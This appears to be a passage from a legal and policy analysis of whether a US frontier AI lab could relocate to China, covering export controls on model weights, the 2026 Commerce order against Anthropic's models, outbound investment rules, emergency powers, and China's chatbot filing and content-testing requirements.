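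Lawyers disagree about how much of the rule is still on the books. Harvard Law Review treats the list entry for weights as gone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing the rule, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) likewise says that the entry, numbered 4E091, exists but BIS does not enforce it. BIS's May 2026 guidance fits the second account better, since it refers to chip requirements from the rule as part of the current regulations and says only that BIS is not enforcing the new obligations. If the entry for weights is also still on the books, the government could revive the control without writing a new rule, by announcing that it will enforce the entry.

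For now, exporting model weights does not in itself require a licence. A lab could still need one because of the recipient or the intended use, or because the Commerce Department has sent it a letter requiring one.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Commerce sent such a letter to Anthropic in June 2026. The company had two new models. Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. Fable 5 was essentially the same model with added safeguards, and was available to the public.

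Within days of Fable 5's release, the government learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Reddie writes that the information came from a researcher at Amazon, through its chief executive, Andy Jassy. Kessler would not confirm this to the House committee and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw could turn the model into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

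At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This included foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

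On 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter that dropped the requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign staff and for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, but offered no exemption for Fable 5. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access.

Commerce had cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach or serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

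Section 744.22 was a strange basis for such a broad letter. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave public grounds for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using such concerns to justify a worldwide requirement.

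The more basic objection was that Anthropic had not exported anything. Fable 5 runs on Anthropic's servers, and users send prompts and get answers back without ever seeing the weights or the code. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that legislators thought BIS needed new powers to control remote use.

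One of Commerce's possible answers was distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If this passes on enough of the model's abilities, access could amount to a release of the technology behind it. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would work, because the regulations leave object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, out of the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a controlled release.

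Rozenshtein suggests a better argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberattack tool might be an export. This argument would support controlling particular dangerous answers. It would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

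No court had decided these questions before Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

### Would the same objections protect a lab that moved to China?

Most doubts about the June order concern people who use a model through a server. A lab that moved to China would take the weights with it, so the government would have a much stronger legal position. Harvard Law Review concludes that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the actual technology.

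A lab's lawyers could argue that weights are more like object code, since only a computer can read or use them. If a court agreed, the lab might be able to share weights with a Chinese employee in San Francisco without making a deemed export. The argument would not help the lab move to China, because copying the weights to a server in Shanghai is a transmission out of the United States, and that part of the definition of an export makes no exception for object code.

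A lab could not avoid these controls by encrypting its files and storing them in China. The regulations do not treat sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad as an export if the company uses strong end-to-end encryption. But this exception does not apply if the company intentionally stores the files in any of a group of countries that includes China.

Section 744.22 would also make more sense, because it covers China and Commerce could argue that Chinese military intelligence might get hold of weights on a server there. The section applies to any item subject to the regulations, so BIS would not have to put weights back on the control list before sending a letter. The lab could still challenge the government's assessment of the risk, but it could no longer argue that nothing had left the country or that the order was unrelated to the countries the rule covers.

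The government's position is weaker on timing. Moving data centres takes months, but a lab could copy its weights abroad before Commerce heard about the plan. Because BIS does not enforce a general control on weights, the transfer might be lawful if the lab had no reason to think a restricted user would receive them. A letter sent the next day could stop later versions and further technical help, but it could not bring back the first copy. A standing licence requirement for weights would close this gap.

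The US government would be unlikely to let Anthropic send its weights to Shanghai, since it was prepared to cut off the company's Canadian customers. S&P Global also reported Kessler's warning that BIS could restrict the spread of a lab's models if the lab did not follow the procedure in the June executive order. But BIS has not always been strict with China. By July 2026 it had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. The government has also approved chip sales to companies on a Pentagon list.

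### Know-how and the people who carry it

The regulations restrict know-how less tightly. They do not stop an American engineer from taking a job in Beijing simply because of what she knows. If she explained controlled technology to Chinese colleagues there, that would be a release and could require a licence, but BIS does not generally enforce controls on know-how about training AI models. The regulations do not cover published research or the results of fundamental research.

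The Commerce Department could send a letter about a lab's unpublished training methods, as it did about Anthropic's models. The letter would be hard to enforce, because officials cannot inspect employees' conversations in a Beijing office the way they can inspect a shipment of servers. Officials would have to rely on witnesses and messages, or on the employees' fear of prosecution if they returned to the United States.

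Strict controls would also hurt the labs that stayed. Many of their researchers are foreign nationals, and every exchange with them about controlled technology could be a deemed export. Rozenshtein warned that the June order might shut out some of the people who could fix the problem it addressed, and that a lasting control on weights would make it hard for American labs to recruit abroad. Commerce seems to have accepted at least part of this argument, since its second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement. A future rule on weights could also exempt foreign staff working in the United States and still forbid sending the weights to China.

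### Published weights and possible new rules

US export regulations do not cover published software and information, including open-weight models, so a company in Shanghai can use one without an American licence. The exception reflects the US Constitution's protection of free access to information, and Reddie notes that nobody could contain a model after its release anyway.

In theory, a lab could use this exception to get its weights to China by publishing them. But that would also give them to all its competitors, and the lab would lose most of what made the weights worth moving. The exception also doesn't cover the chips needed to run the model. The Harvard Law Review suggests Anthropic might have used the exception in June because its models were already widely used. This seems doubtful for the weights, which Anthropic had kept private.

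Kessler said in July that he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, and pointed to the voluntary testing scheme in the June executive order as the current framework. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set out which technical features make a model subject to control by using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items awaiting permanent classification. All labs would then know in advance when they needed a licence, which they can't know while Commerce imposes licence requirements through private letters. BIS does not appear to have published such a rule as of early December 2026.

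## Investment review, emergency powers and ties to Washington

Besides the export controls on the chips, weights and know-how that a lab would take to China, other American laws apply to the money and ownership behind a move. The most important is the outbound investment rule, which already bans an American lab from setting up a Chinese subsidiary to train a frontier model, even if the subsidiary uses only Chinese chips.

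### Why CFIUS could stop a sale but not a departure

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that examines foreign deals for risks to national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), CFIUS reviews a small part of foreign investment in the United States, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could put an American business under foreign control. A 2018 law strengthened its powers over businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

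A Chinese company that tried to buy OpenAI or Anthropic would face a CFIUS review and almost certainly fail it. A minority stake could also trigger a review if it came with a board seat or access to the lab's nonpublic technical information. So could a joint venture, if the lab contributed part of its American business and the Chinese partner could end up controlling that part. CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can block it.

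In each of these cases a foreign party acquires something in the United States. A lab that spent its own money on a data centre in Shanghai would be investing abroad, which CFIUS has no authority to review. Even a new Chinese parent company might not give CFIUS jurisdiction, because the committee's regulations generally do not treat a company as foreign if Americans ultimately own most of it. The lab's American shareholders could swap their shares for shares in a Shanghai holding company and argue that there was no foreign buyer.

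### The outbound investment rule

Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury has run a separate programme for American investment in Chinese technology. Investors have to work out for themselves whether its rules ban a deal, require them to notify the Treasury or do not apply. Unlike CFIUS, the programme does not involve reviewing deals one by one.

The Department of the Treasury's rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), binds "U.S. persons", which means American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. It covers certain work on chips, quantum technology and AI.

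The rule covers greenfield investment, in which a company builds a new operation, as well as share purchases. An American company makes a covered investment if it buys, leases or develops property or operations in China and knows or plans that this will result in a Chinese person or company doing the listed work. A joint venture with a Chinese partner also counts, wherever it is located.

For AI, the consequences depend on what the model is for and how many computing operations went into training it. In October 2026, the Treasury proposed replacing most of these distinctions with a general ban.

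| AI system that the Chinese company develops | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations or fewer, ordinary civilian use | No duty | Ban |
| Any size, for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | At least a notice | Ban |
| More than 10^23 operations | Notice within 30 days of completing the deal | Ban |
| More than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
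| More than 10^25 operations | Ban | Ban |
| Any size, for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Ban | Ban |

The lower threshold for biological data covers models that learn mainly from material such as DNA or protein sequences. The partner's identity can also turn a notice requirement into a ban. For example, the rule bans any listed AI work with a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, which has included Z.ai since January 2025.

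### A frontier training run in Shanghai

Suppose an American lab plans to train its next model in a new Shanghai subsidiary, using 3 × 10^26 operations. The rule applies as follows:

1. The lab is a U.S. person because it is an American company.
2. The subsidiary counts as Chinese because it is a company under Chinese law, even if the lab owns all of it.
3. Leasing a data centre for the subsidiary is a covered investment, because the lab plans for the subsidiary to develop an AI system there.
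4. The training run is 30 times larger than the 10^25 limit, so the rule bans the investment.

The lab could not easily hide its intentions. The Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) lists business plans, board presentations and letters to the relevant government among the evidence of what a company "plans". The exception for dealings between a parent and its foreign subsidiary covers only work outside the listed activities, or listed work that the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025.

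California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold of the outbound investment ban. An American lab that trained such a model in a Chinese subsidiary to escape SB 53 would therefore break federal law.

Changing the corporate structure would not help much. If the lab sent the money through a subsidiary in Singapore, it would still have to take all reasonable steps to prevent the investment. The Treasury would treat an unincorporated branch of the lab in Shanghai as a U.S. person, but the rule's definition of an "entity" includes branches, so a branch that does its business in China probably counts as a Chinese entity as well. Its Chinese engineers would also count as Chinese persons doing the listed work.

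The Shanghai holding company that might get past CFIUS would still be affected by the outbound rule, because Americans who accepted its shares would be acquiring part of a Chinese AI developer. The rule exempts publicly traded shares, so a lab that listed on a stock exchange might be able to keep its small American shareholders. The exemption does not cover investors with special rights, such as the right to appoint a director, and labs depend on those investors for large amounts of money.

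When the Treasury issued the rule, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. A lab that put $10 billion into a Shanghai data centre could face a $20 billion fine. The Treasury can also void the deal, force the lab to sell what it bought, or refer the case to the attorney general for prosecution.

This rule does not generally cover licensing or consulting contracts unless the parties use them to evade it, but export controls may still apply to those contracts. A lab can ask the Treasury to exempt an investment on national interest grounds. The Treasury would consider the effect on American technological leadership, among other things, so a lab moving its frontier work to China would have trouble justifying an exemption.

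### The COINS Act and the rules due in 2027

The outbound rule originally rested on an executive order, which a later president could have withdrawn. Congress gave it a firmer basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The Act's provisions last for seven years, and the Treasury must issue new regulations under it by 13 March 2027. The existing rule stays in force until then.

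The Act left most of the detail to the Treasury, and lawyers did not expect much to change. *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, said the Act largely wrote existing rules into law. The law firm Steptoe, however, thought the Act's new definitions could matter a great deal, depending on how the Treasury wrote the regulations.

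The Treasury's proposal of 22 October 2026 goes well beyond codification. It would ban American investment in Chinese developers of any "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The term is much broader than it sounds, because the Treasury took it from an executive order of 29 September in which Trump renamed AI as super intelligence (Stan, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, 2026).

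Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* says the Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because the technology is changing too fast for a single number to identify advanced models. The new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, robots and autonomous vehicles. The proposal also applies a test based on where a company does most of its business, regardless of its formal headquarters, so a lab could not avoid the ban by registering in the Cayman Islands and doing its work in Beijing.

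The proposal would change little for frontier training runs, which the current rule already bans. It would have a larger effect on the smaller operations that American companies have in China or might open there. An American carmaker that built a new centre in Shanghai to adapt its driver-assistance software, as Tesla has done, might fall under the ban. Much would depend on how the Treasury defines the exception for dealings within a company, which the COINS Act keeps.

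The public can comment until 7 December, so the final rule may be narrower. The Treasury has also received fewer notices under the existing programme than the programme's length would suggest. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notices of chip and AI investments in roughly 21 months.

### What the president can block in an emergency

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president act against a particular company without waiting for a new regulation or a vote in Congress. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. According to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), he can then bar anyone under American jurisdiction from acquiring or exercising rights over property in which a foreign country or its nationals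 have an interest.

A lab moving to China would create such foreign interests almost immediately, because it would need a Chinese landlord, a Chinese bank and probably a Chinese subsidiary. The president could block its payments to all of them. President Biden laid the legal groundwork in August 2023, when he declared an emergency over Chinese progress in sensitive technologies, including AI. IEEPA is less useful against a purely domestic deal. If a lab sold its office building to a buyer in California, the president probably could not act until the money was on its way abroad.

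IEEPA has one exemption that could matter for model weights. Under the Berman Amendment, the president may not use the Act to directly or indirectly restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on this exemption to block Trump's ban on new downloads of TikTok. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order to Anthropic, Fable and its answers are arguably informational materials too. Legion LegalTech made the same argument in its lawsuit.

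If a court agreed that IEEPA's exemption covers model weights, the president could not use the act to stop a lab from sending its weights to Shanghai. He could still use export controls, which come from a different statute without this exemption. He could also use IEEPA to freeze the lab's bank accounts and block its leases. The lab could then do little with the weights, because it could not pay for the electricity to run them.

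Training data and customer records come under a separate Justice Department rule, *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025). It applies to large collections of data such as biometric identifiers, precise locations and genetic information. CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) reproduces the section that bans Americans from selling or licensing such data to China or to Chinese-controlled companies. In one of its examples, the American subsidiary of a Chinese company would break the rule if it licensed to its parent a chatbot that can reveal the personal data in its training set.

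A lab could reduce the problem by removing personal data before moving, but it would lose some of what it had learned about its customers. This rule would make a move to China harder and more expensive, but would not prevent one by itself.

### Redwood Research's case that a lab could not leave

Redwood Research argues that a frontier lab probably cannot leave the US, in part because of powers the government already has. Without approval from Congress, the executive branch could use export controls to keep the lab's chips in the country and IEEPA to keep its money there. Company leaders who tried to move anyway could go to prison.

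The essay also argues that a lab could not leave in secret. Smugglers often carry chips in batches of a few thousand, far fewer than a frontier lab would need, and the government can easily watch the large data centres that hold a lab's chips. Banks, shipping companies and advisers would face penalties for helping, so the lab would have to do almost everything alone.

The lab could leave its American assets behind and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. It would lose its American investors and bank accounts, and any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would avoid it. Washington could also press chipmakers not to supply it, by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software.

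These financial obstacles would be smaller in China than in most other countries. China has its own payment systems, and some of its banks are willing to do business that draws American sanctions. Bank of Kunlun, for example, kept serving Iranian customers after the United States cut it off from the American financial system in 2012. China also has its own chipmakers, although an American lab would have to give up better hardware to use their chips. A lab that lost access to dollars and Nvidia chips could therefore keep operating in Shanghai, but it would find it very hard to stay at the frontier.

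Finally, Redwood Research argues that the government would have the political will to act. It compares a frontier lab's departure to the weapons maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects that the president would respond with drastic measures. The essay cites the government's purchase of a 10% stake in Intel, the 2025 AI Action Plan's description of AI dominance as a "national security imperative", and public support for restricting exports of powerful models.

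No frontier lab has tried to leave, so all of this evidence is indirect. The government's approval of H200 sales to Chinese companies might suggest that it cares less about keeping AI at home than Redwood Research believes. Redwood answers that chip sales leave the profits, jobs and tax revenue in the United States, and that Washington can stop them later but would struggle to bring a lab back. The October investment proposal, which came from the same administration that had loosened the chip rules, supports this answer. Rhodium Group considers the proposal a sign that competition with China limits how far Trump will go in making deals with Beijing.

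Redwood Research concludes that AI companies cannot use relocation as a bargaining chip. This seems right for a threat to move a whole lab to China, because legislators can point to laws that would stop it. It does not apply to a threat to leave California for Texas, because no federal law prevents that move. A lab can also threaten to build its next data centre abroad while keeping its headquarters at home. Redwood Research expects a backlash against that too, but Washington has supported some such projects, including the Abu Dhabi data centre complex that OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025.

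The conclusion could also worry people who want strong safety rules, because a government that treats a lab badly has little reason to stop if the lab cannot leave. Redwood Research notes that blocking a departure is much easier than nationalising a company, because the president generally cannot seize private property without Congress. An administration could therefore keep a lab in the country, and under its influence, without taking ownership of it.

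### Courts, individuals and friendlier countries

A lab could ask a court to block an order to hold its assets. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs, which shows that judges will limit emergency powers even when a president considers them central to his policy. Redwood Research argues that tariffs are taxes, while an order to hold a lab's assets would be a restriction. The distinction is a good one, because Congress wrote IEEPA to let presidents block and prohibit foreign transactions, and presidents have used it that way for decades.

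The lab might do better with a narrower argument, for example that its weights are informational materials or that the government was punishing it for its opinions. Courts can also move quickly, as the judge in the TikTok case did by acting within days of the government's announcement. But a temporary win against one order would leave the lab exposed to others. It would have to defeat the export controls, the investment rule and any asset freeze separately, while its customers and staff waited to see whether it would survive.

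The government has much less power over individuals. Redwood Research accepts that the measures it describes probably would not stop people from leaving with their own money. According to the Treasury's FAQs, Americans may work for Chinese companies that receive restricted investment, and the outbound rule lets them accept shares in such a company as pay. An American executive there could not legally approve a deal that the rule bans for Americans, but could comply by taking no part in the deal.

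The outbound rule treats American and Chinese founders differently. An American citizen remains a U.S. person after moving to Shanghai, so she could not legally invest in her own frontier AI company there. A Chinese researcher without U.S. permanent residence is a U.S. person only while in the country, so the rule would no longer apply to her if she went home and founded the same company. China could therefore gain a good deal of American know-how through people who change jobs, without any lab moving. Their decisions probably depend more on pay, visas and family than on a lab's duty to publish a safety framework.

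A lab that wanted to relocate as a company would find almost any rich democracy legally easier than China. The current outbound investment rule names only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The proposed rule would add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, as well as Venezuela if that country met the draft's conditions. An American lab can lawfully pay for a frontier training run in London, as Google already does through DeepMind, and could do the same in Tokyo if it had the chips.

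To stop a lab from moving to Britain, the president would have to rely on export controls or argue that the move created an extraordinary threat from abroad. Redwood Research thinks he would do so, because even an ally might use frontier AI against American interests and the United States would lose influence over it. That is plausible, but nobody has yet had to make that political decision. For China, Congress and the Treasury have already made most of it. The essay's conclusion is therefore stronger for China than for the places a lab would be more likely to move to.

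### American investors, defence contracts and Chinese customers

The labs' owners and suppliers would be another obstacle. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to large American companies with shareholders, buildings and advertising businesses in the United States, so they cannot leave without their parents' agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, but they depend heavily on a few American technology companies:

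- Microsoft came out of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 with about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.
- Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024 and supplies much of its computing power.
- Google is also both a shareholder in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers.

The outbound rule would ban these companies from taking shares in a lab's Chinese successor if it trained frontier models, unless an exception applied. They could keep their shares in the American company, but those would be worth much less once its staff and models had gone. They would therefore have strong reason to oppose the move, and as the lab's cloud suppliers they could refuse to help with it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also raised money from sovereign funds in the Gulf, which might welcome a lab in Abu Dhabi or Doha but would gain nothing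 obvious from one in Beijing.

Government work also ties the labs to the United States. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The money is small next to the billions these companies spend on computing. The contracts matter more because they bring security clearances, access to classified work and trust from other customers who follow the Pentagon's lead. A company that came under Chinese jurisdiction could not expect to keep any of these.

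In September 2025 Anthropic also announced that it would not serve companies more than 50% owned by businesses headquartered in China or other unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. It gave as its reason that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services. If Anthropic moved its headquarters to Beijing, it would be subject to the same legal duties.

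A company can change its terms of service in a day, so the ban is not a legal barrier, but it shows how much a lab would have to reverse to move to China. Anthropic has given up Chinese revenue and publicly argued for stricter controls on chips for China. Its staff, investors and American customers would notice if it then accepted Chinese jurisdiction.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the government over military use of Claude is the best evidence of how a lab behaves under heavy government pressure, although it did not concern safety regulation. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep a company's products out of defence work. Redwood Research cites the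 case to argue that a lab that tried to leave would face a much harsher response, since Anthropic risked losing all defence contracts "merely for disputing usage terms".

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested the rehearing on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

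The two rulings suggest how a court might treat an order that stopped a lab from leaving. The lab could rely on the California decision if officials had said openly that they wanted to punish it for its views. But the appeals court's decision suggests that judges might accept a security reason, which the government seems more likely to give for a move to China. If a company's control over its models can be a security risk while it is in San Francisco, the government could easily argue that the risk grows when the company answers to the Chinese government.

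The designation gives Anthropic reasons both to stay in the United States and to leave. A company that needs American courts, investors and customers has a strong interest in settling with the government, and any sign that it was preparing to leave would help officials who call it a security risk. But a lab that loses government work has less to lose by moving, and its leaders may start to doubt that they can run the company by their own principles if it stays.

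So far Anthropic has stayed in the United States and gone to court. It also negotiated with the Commerce Department in June, when the government's order led it to switch off its two newest models. These government actions harmed the company much more than anything in SB 53, which it supported. Since they have not driven it abroad, a duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor is unlikely to, although a long pause in training could.

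China would also be an odd choice for Anthropic, which objected to the US government using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Treasury restricted investment in China in its outbound rule partly because the Chinese government can compel companies to hand technology to its military, intelligence and surveillance agencies.

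## What China would require of a lab that came

A frontier lab that Washington allowed to leave would still have to meet China's terms for entry, and the relocation argument rests on the assumption that these would be lighter than America's. An American lab that wanted to open in Shanghai, train its next model there and offer a chatbot to the Chinese public would probably need a Chinese partner and government clearance before launch. Its model would also have to pass a test for banned political content. SB 53 requires none of this. But China's written rules on catastrophic harm are lighter, and a lab that trained in China and sold only abroad could avoid most of the duties that apply to services offered to the Chinese public.

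### Who could own the Chinese business

The lab could probably own a research company in Shanghai outright. Running a public chatbot would be harder, because China treats most commercial online services as value-added telecommunications, which need a licence. Under the 2024 negative list, the government's list of restrictions on foreign investment, foreigners may own no more than half of most companies that provide such services. They may not invest at all in online news, online publishing or internet video. China's 2023 measures on generative AI confirm that these limits apply to AI services with foreign investors.

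Since April 2024, a pilot scheme has let foreign companies fully own data centres and some online services in parts of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen and in Hainan. It excludes news, publishing and video. A chatbot that summarises current events and writes articles comes close to news and publishing, so the lab could not rely on the pilot to let it operate without a Chinese partner.

American technology companies have long accepted such partners. A Chinese company, 21Vianet, operates Microsoft's Azure cloud in mainland China, and a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government operates Apple's iCloud there. The foreign company supplies the technology, while the Chinese company holds the licence and deals with customers. If a frontier lab worked this way, its partner would probably run the servers holding its model weights.

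Alibaba and many other Chinese internet companies raise foreign money through contracts instead. A Chinese-owned company holds the licence, and the contracts pass its profits to a foreign holding company. A lab could copy this structure, but Chinese citizens would then legally own the licensed business, and the lab would depend on Chinese courts to enforce its contracts with them.

The lab would also have to let the Communist Party operate inside the company. China's Company Law requires companies, including foreign-owned ones, to provide the conditions for Party organisations to operate, and the Party's constitution calls for an organisation wherever at least three Party members work. In some foreign companies, these organisations do little more than hold study sessions.

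Special management shares, often called golden shares, can give the state more influence over a company. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. A fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. No law requires every AI developer to sell such a share, but the state has taken them in companies that shape what the public reads and watches, as a popular chatbot would.

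### The rules a public chatbot must meet

Four sets of rules would apply to the lab's chatbot:

- The algorithm-recommendation rules, issued in 2021, require providers that can influence public opinion to file details of their algorithms with the CAC. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations.
- The deep-synthesis rules, issued in 2022, cover software that generates text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify their users' real identities and label content that could mislead people.
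- The generative-AI measures, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for what their models produce. Content must follow "core socialist values", and training data must come from lawful sources.
- The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require a label that users can see on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

Under the 2023 measures, a service also needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". In practice, this phrase covers general chatbots. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing", in which the provider files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative-AI service with the provincial office.

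This filing works more like a licence than a notification, because a provider that has not completed it cannot lawfully launch its chatbot to the public. The measures also let officials inspect the service afterwards. The lab would have to explain the source and size of its training data and how its algorithms work, and give officials the technical help they needed.

Developers that build on someone else's filed model register with a local office instead of going through the national filing. An American lab could use this easier route only by selling a product based on a filed model, which would usually come from a Chinese competitor.

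The number of completed filings has grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 346 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) gives the first figure, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the year-end figures. The February count is from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The latest is from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), announced on 20 November. The regulator cleared about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026, so developers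 can clearly get through the process. But the announcement does not give the number of applicants that failed or gave up, and nearly all the well-known services on the register are Chinese.

The CAC does not publish a typical waiting time. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that an AI company in Hangzhou failed its first attempt without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and passed on the second attempt after several months. Apple waited more than two years, although it spent part of that time finding Chinese partners. Its July filing did not cover every device, and a headline listed beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reported on 9 November that Apple had completed a further filing for tablets and laptops.

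A foreign lab would probably wait longer for approval than a Chinese one. It would have less experience of what officials consider acceptable, and a dispute between Washington and Beijing unrelated to the model could hold up its application.

### How to test a model for banned content

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, details how to show that a model is acceptable, which the 2023 measures do not explain. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction lists filing, testing and evaluation as its purposes, so a lab that ignored it would have trouble completing a filing.

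The standard lists 31 risks that a model's answers should avoid:

- eight kinds of political and public-order content, such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism, and pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age;
- five commercial violations, including copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets;
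- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy;
- two kinds of failure in sensitive services such as medicine and finance, namely grossly inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones.

The test then works as follows:

1. The lab writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks and every language its service supports. It needs at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others, and it must update the bank every month.
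2. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and people judge the model's answers. They also check at least 1,000 answers with software that looks for keywords or classifies text. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
3. The lab writes a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

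A model could pass a test of the minimum size despite giving 100 bad answers out of 1,000, answering 15 of the 300 forbidden questions, and refusing 15 of the 300 permitted ones.

Without the limit on refusals, a model could most easily avoid banned political content by refusing every question about China. The bank of permitted questions has to cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to discuss Chinese politics often enough to be useful while avoiding statements officials object to.

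Read literally, the standard would require an American lab to retrain its existing model for China. The 90% requirement applies to model-generated content, which the standard defines as what the model produces directly, before any further processing, so the lab could not easily pass by adding a filter. It would also need a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated every week.

Training data may be an even bigger obstacle. The lab must sample each source, such as a website, before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That category includes all the political risks, so it could rule out many foreign news sites. The lab must also combine foreign data with Chinese data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard does not define. It needs each person's consent, or another legal ground, to use data that contain personal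 information. A lab that had already trained its model on a large part of the English-language internet would struggle to prove afterwards that it had met these requirements.

A newcomer would have to meet these requirements, which its Chinese competitors helped to write. The drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

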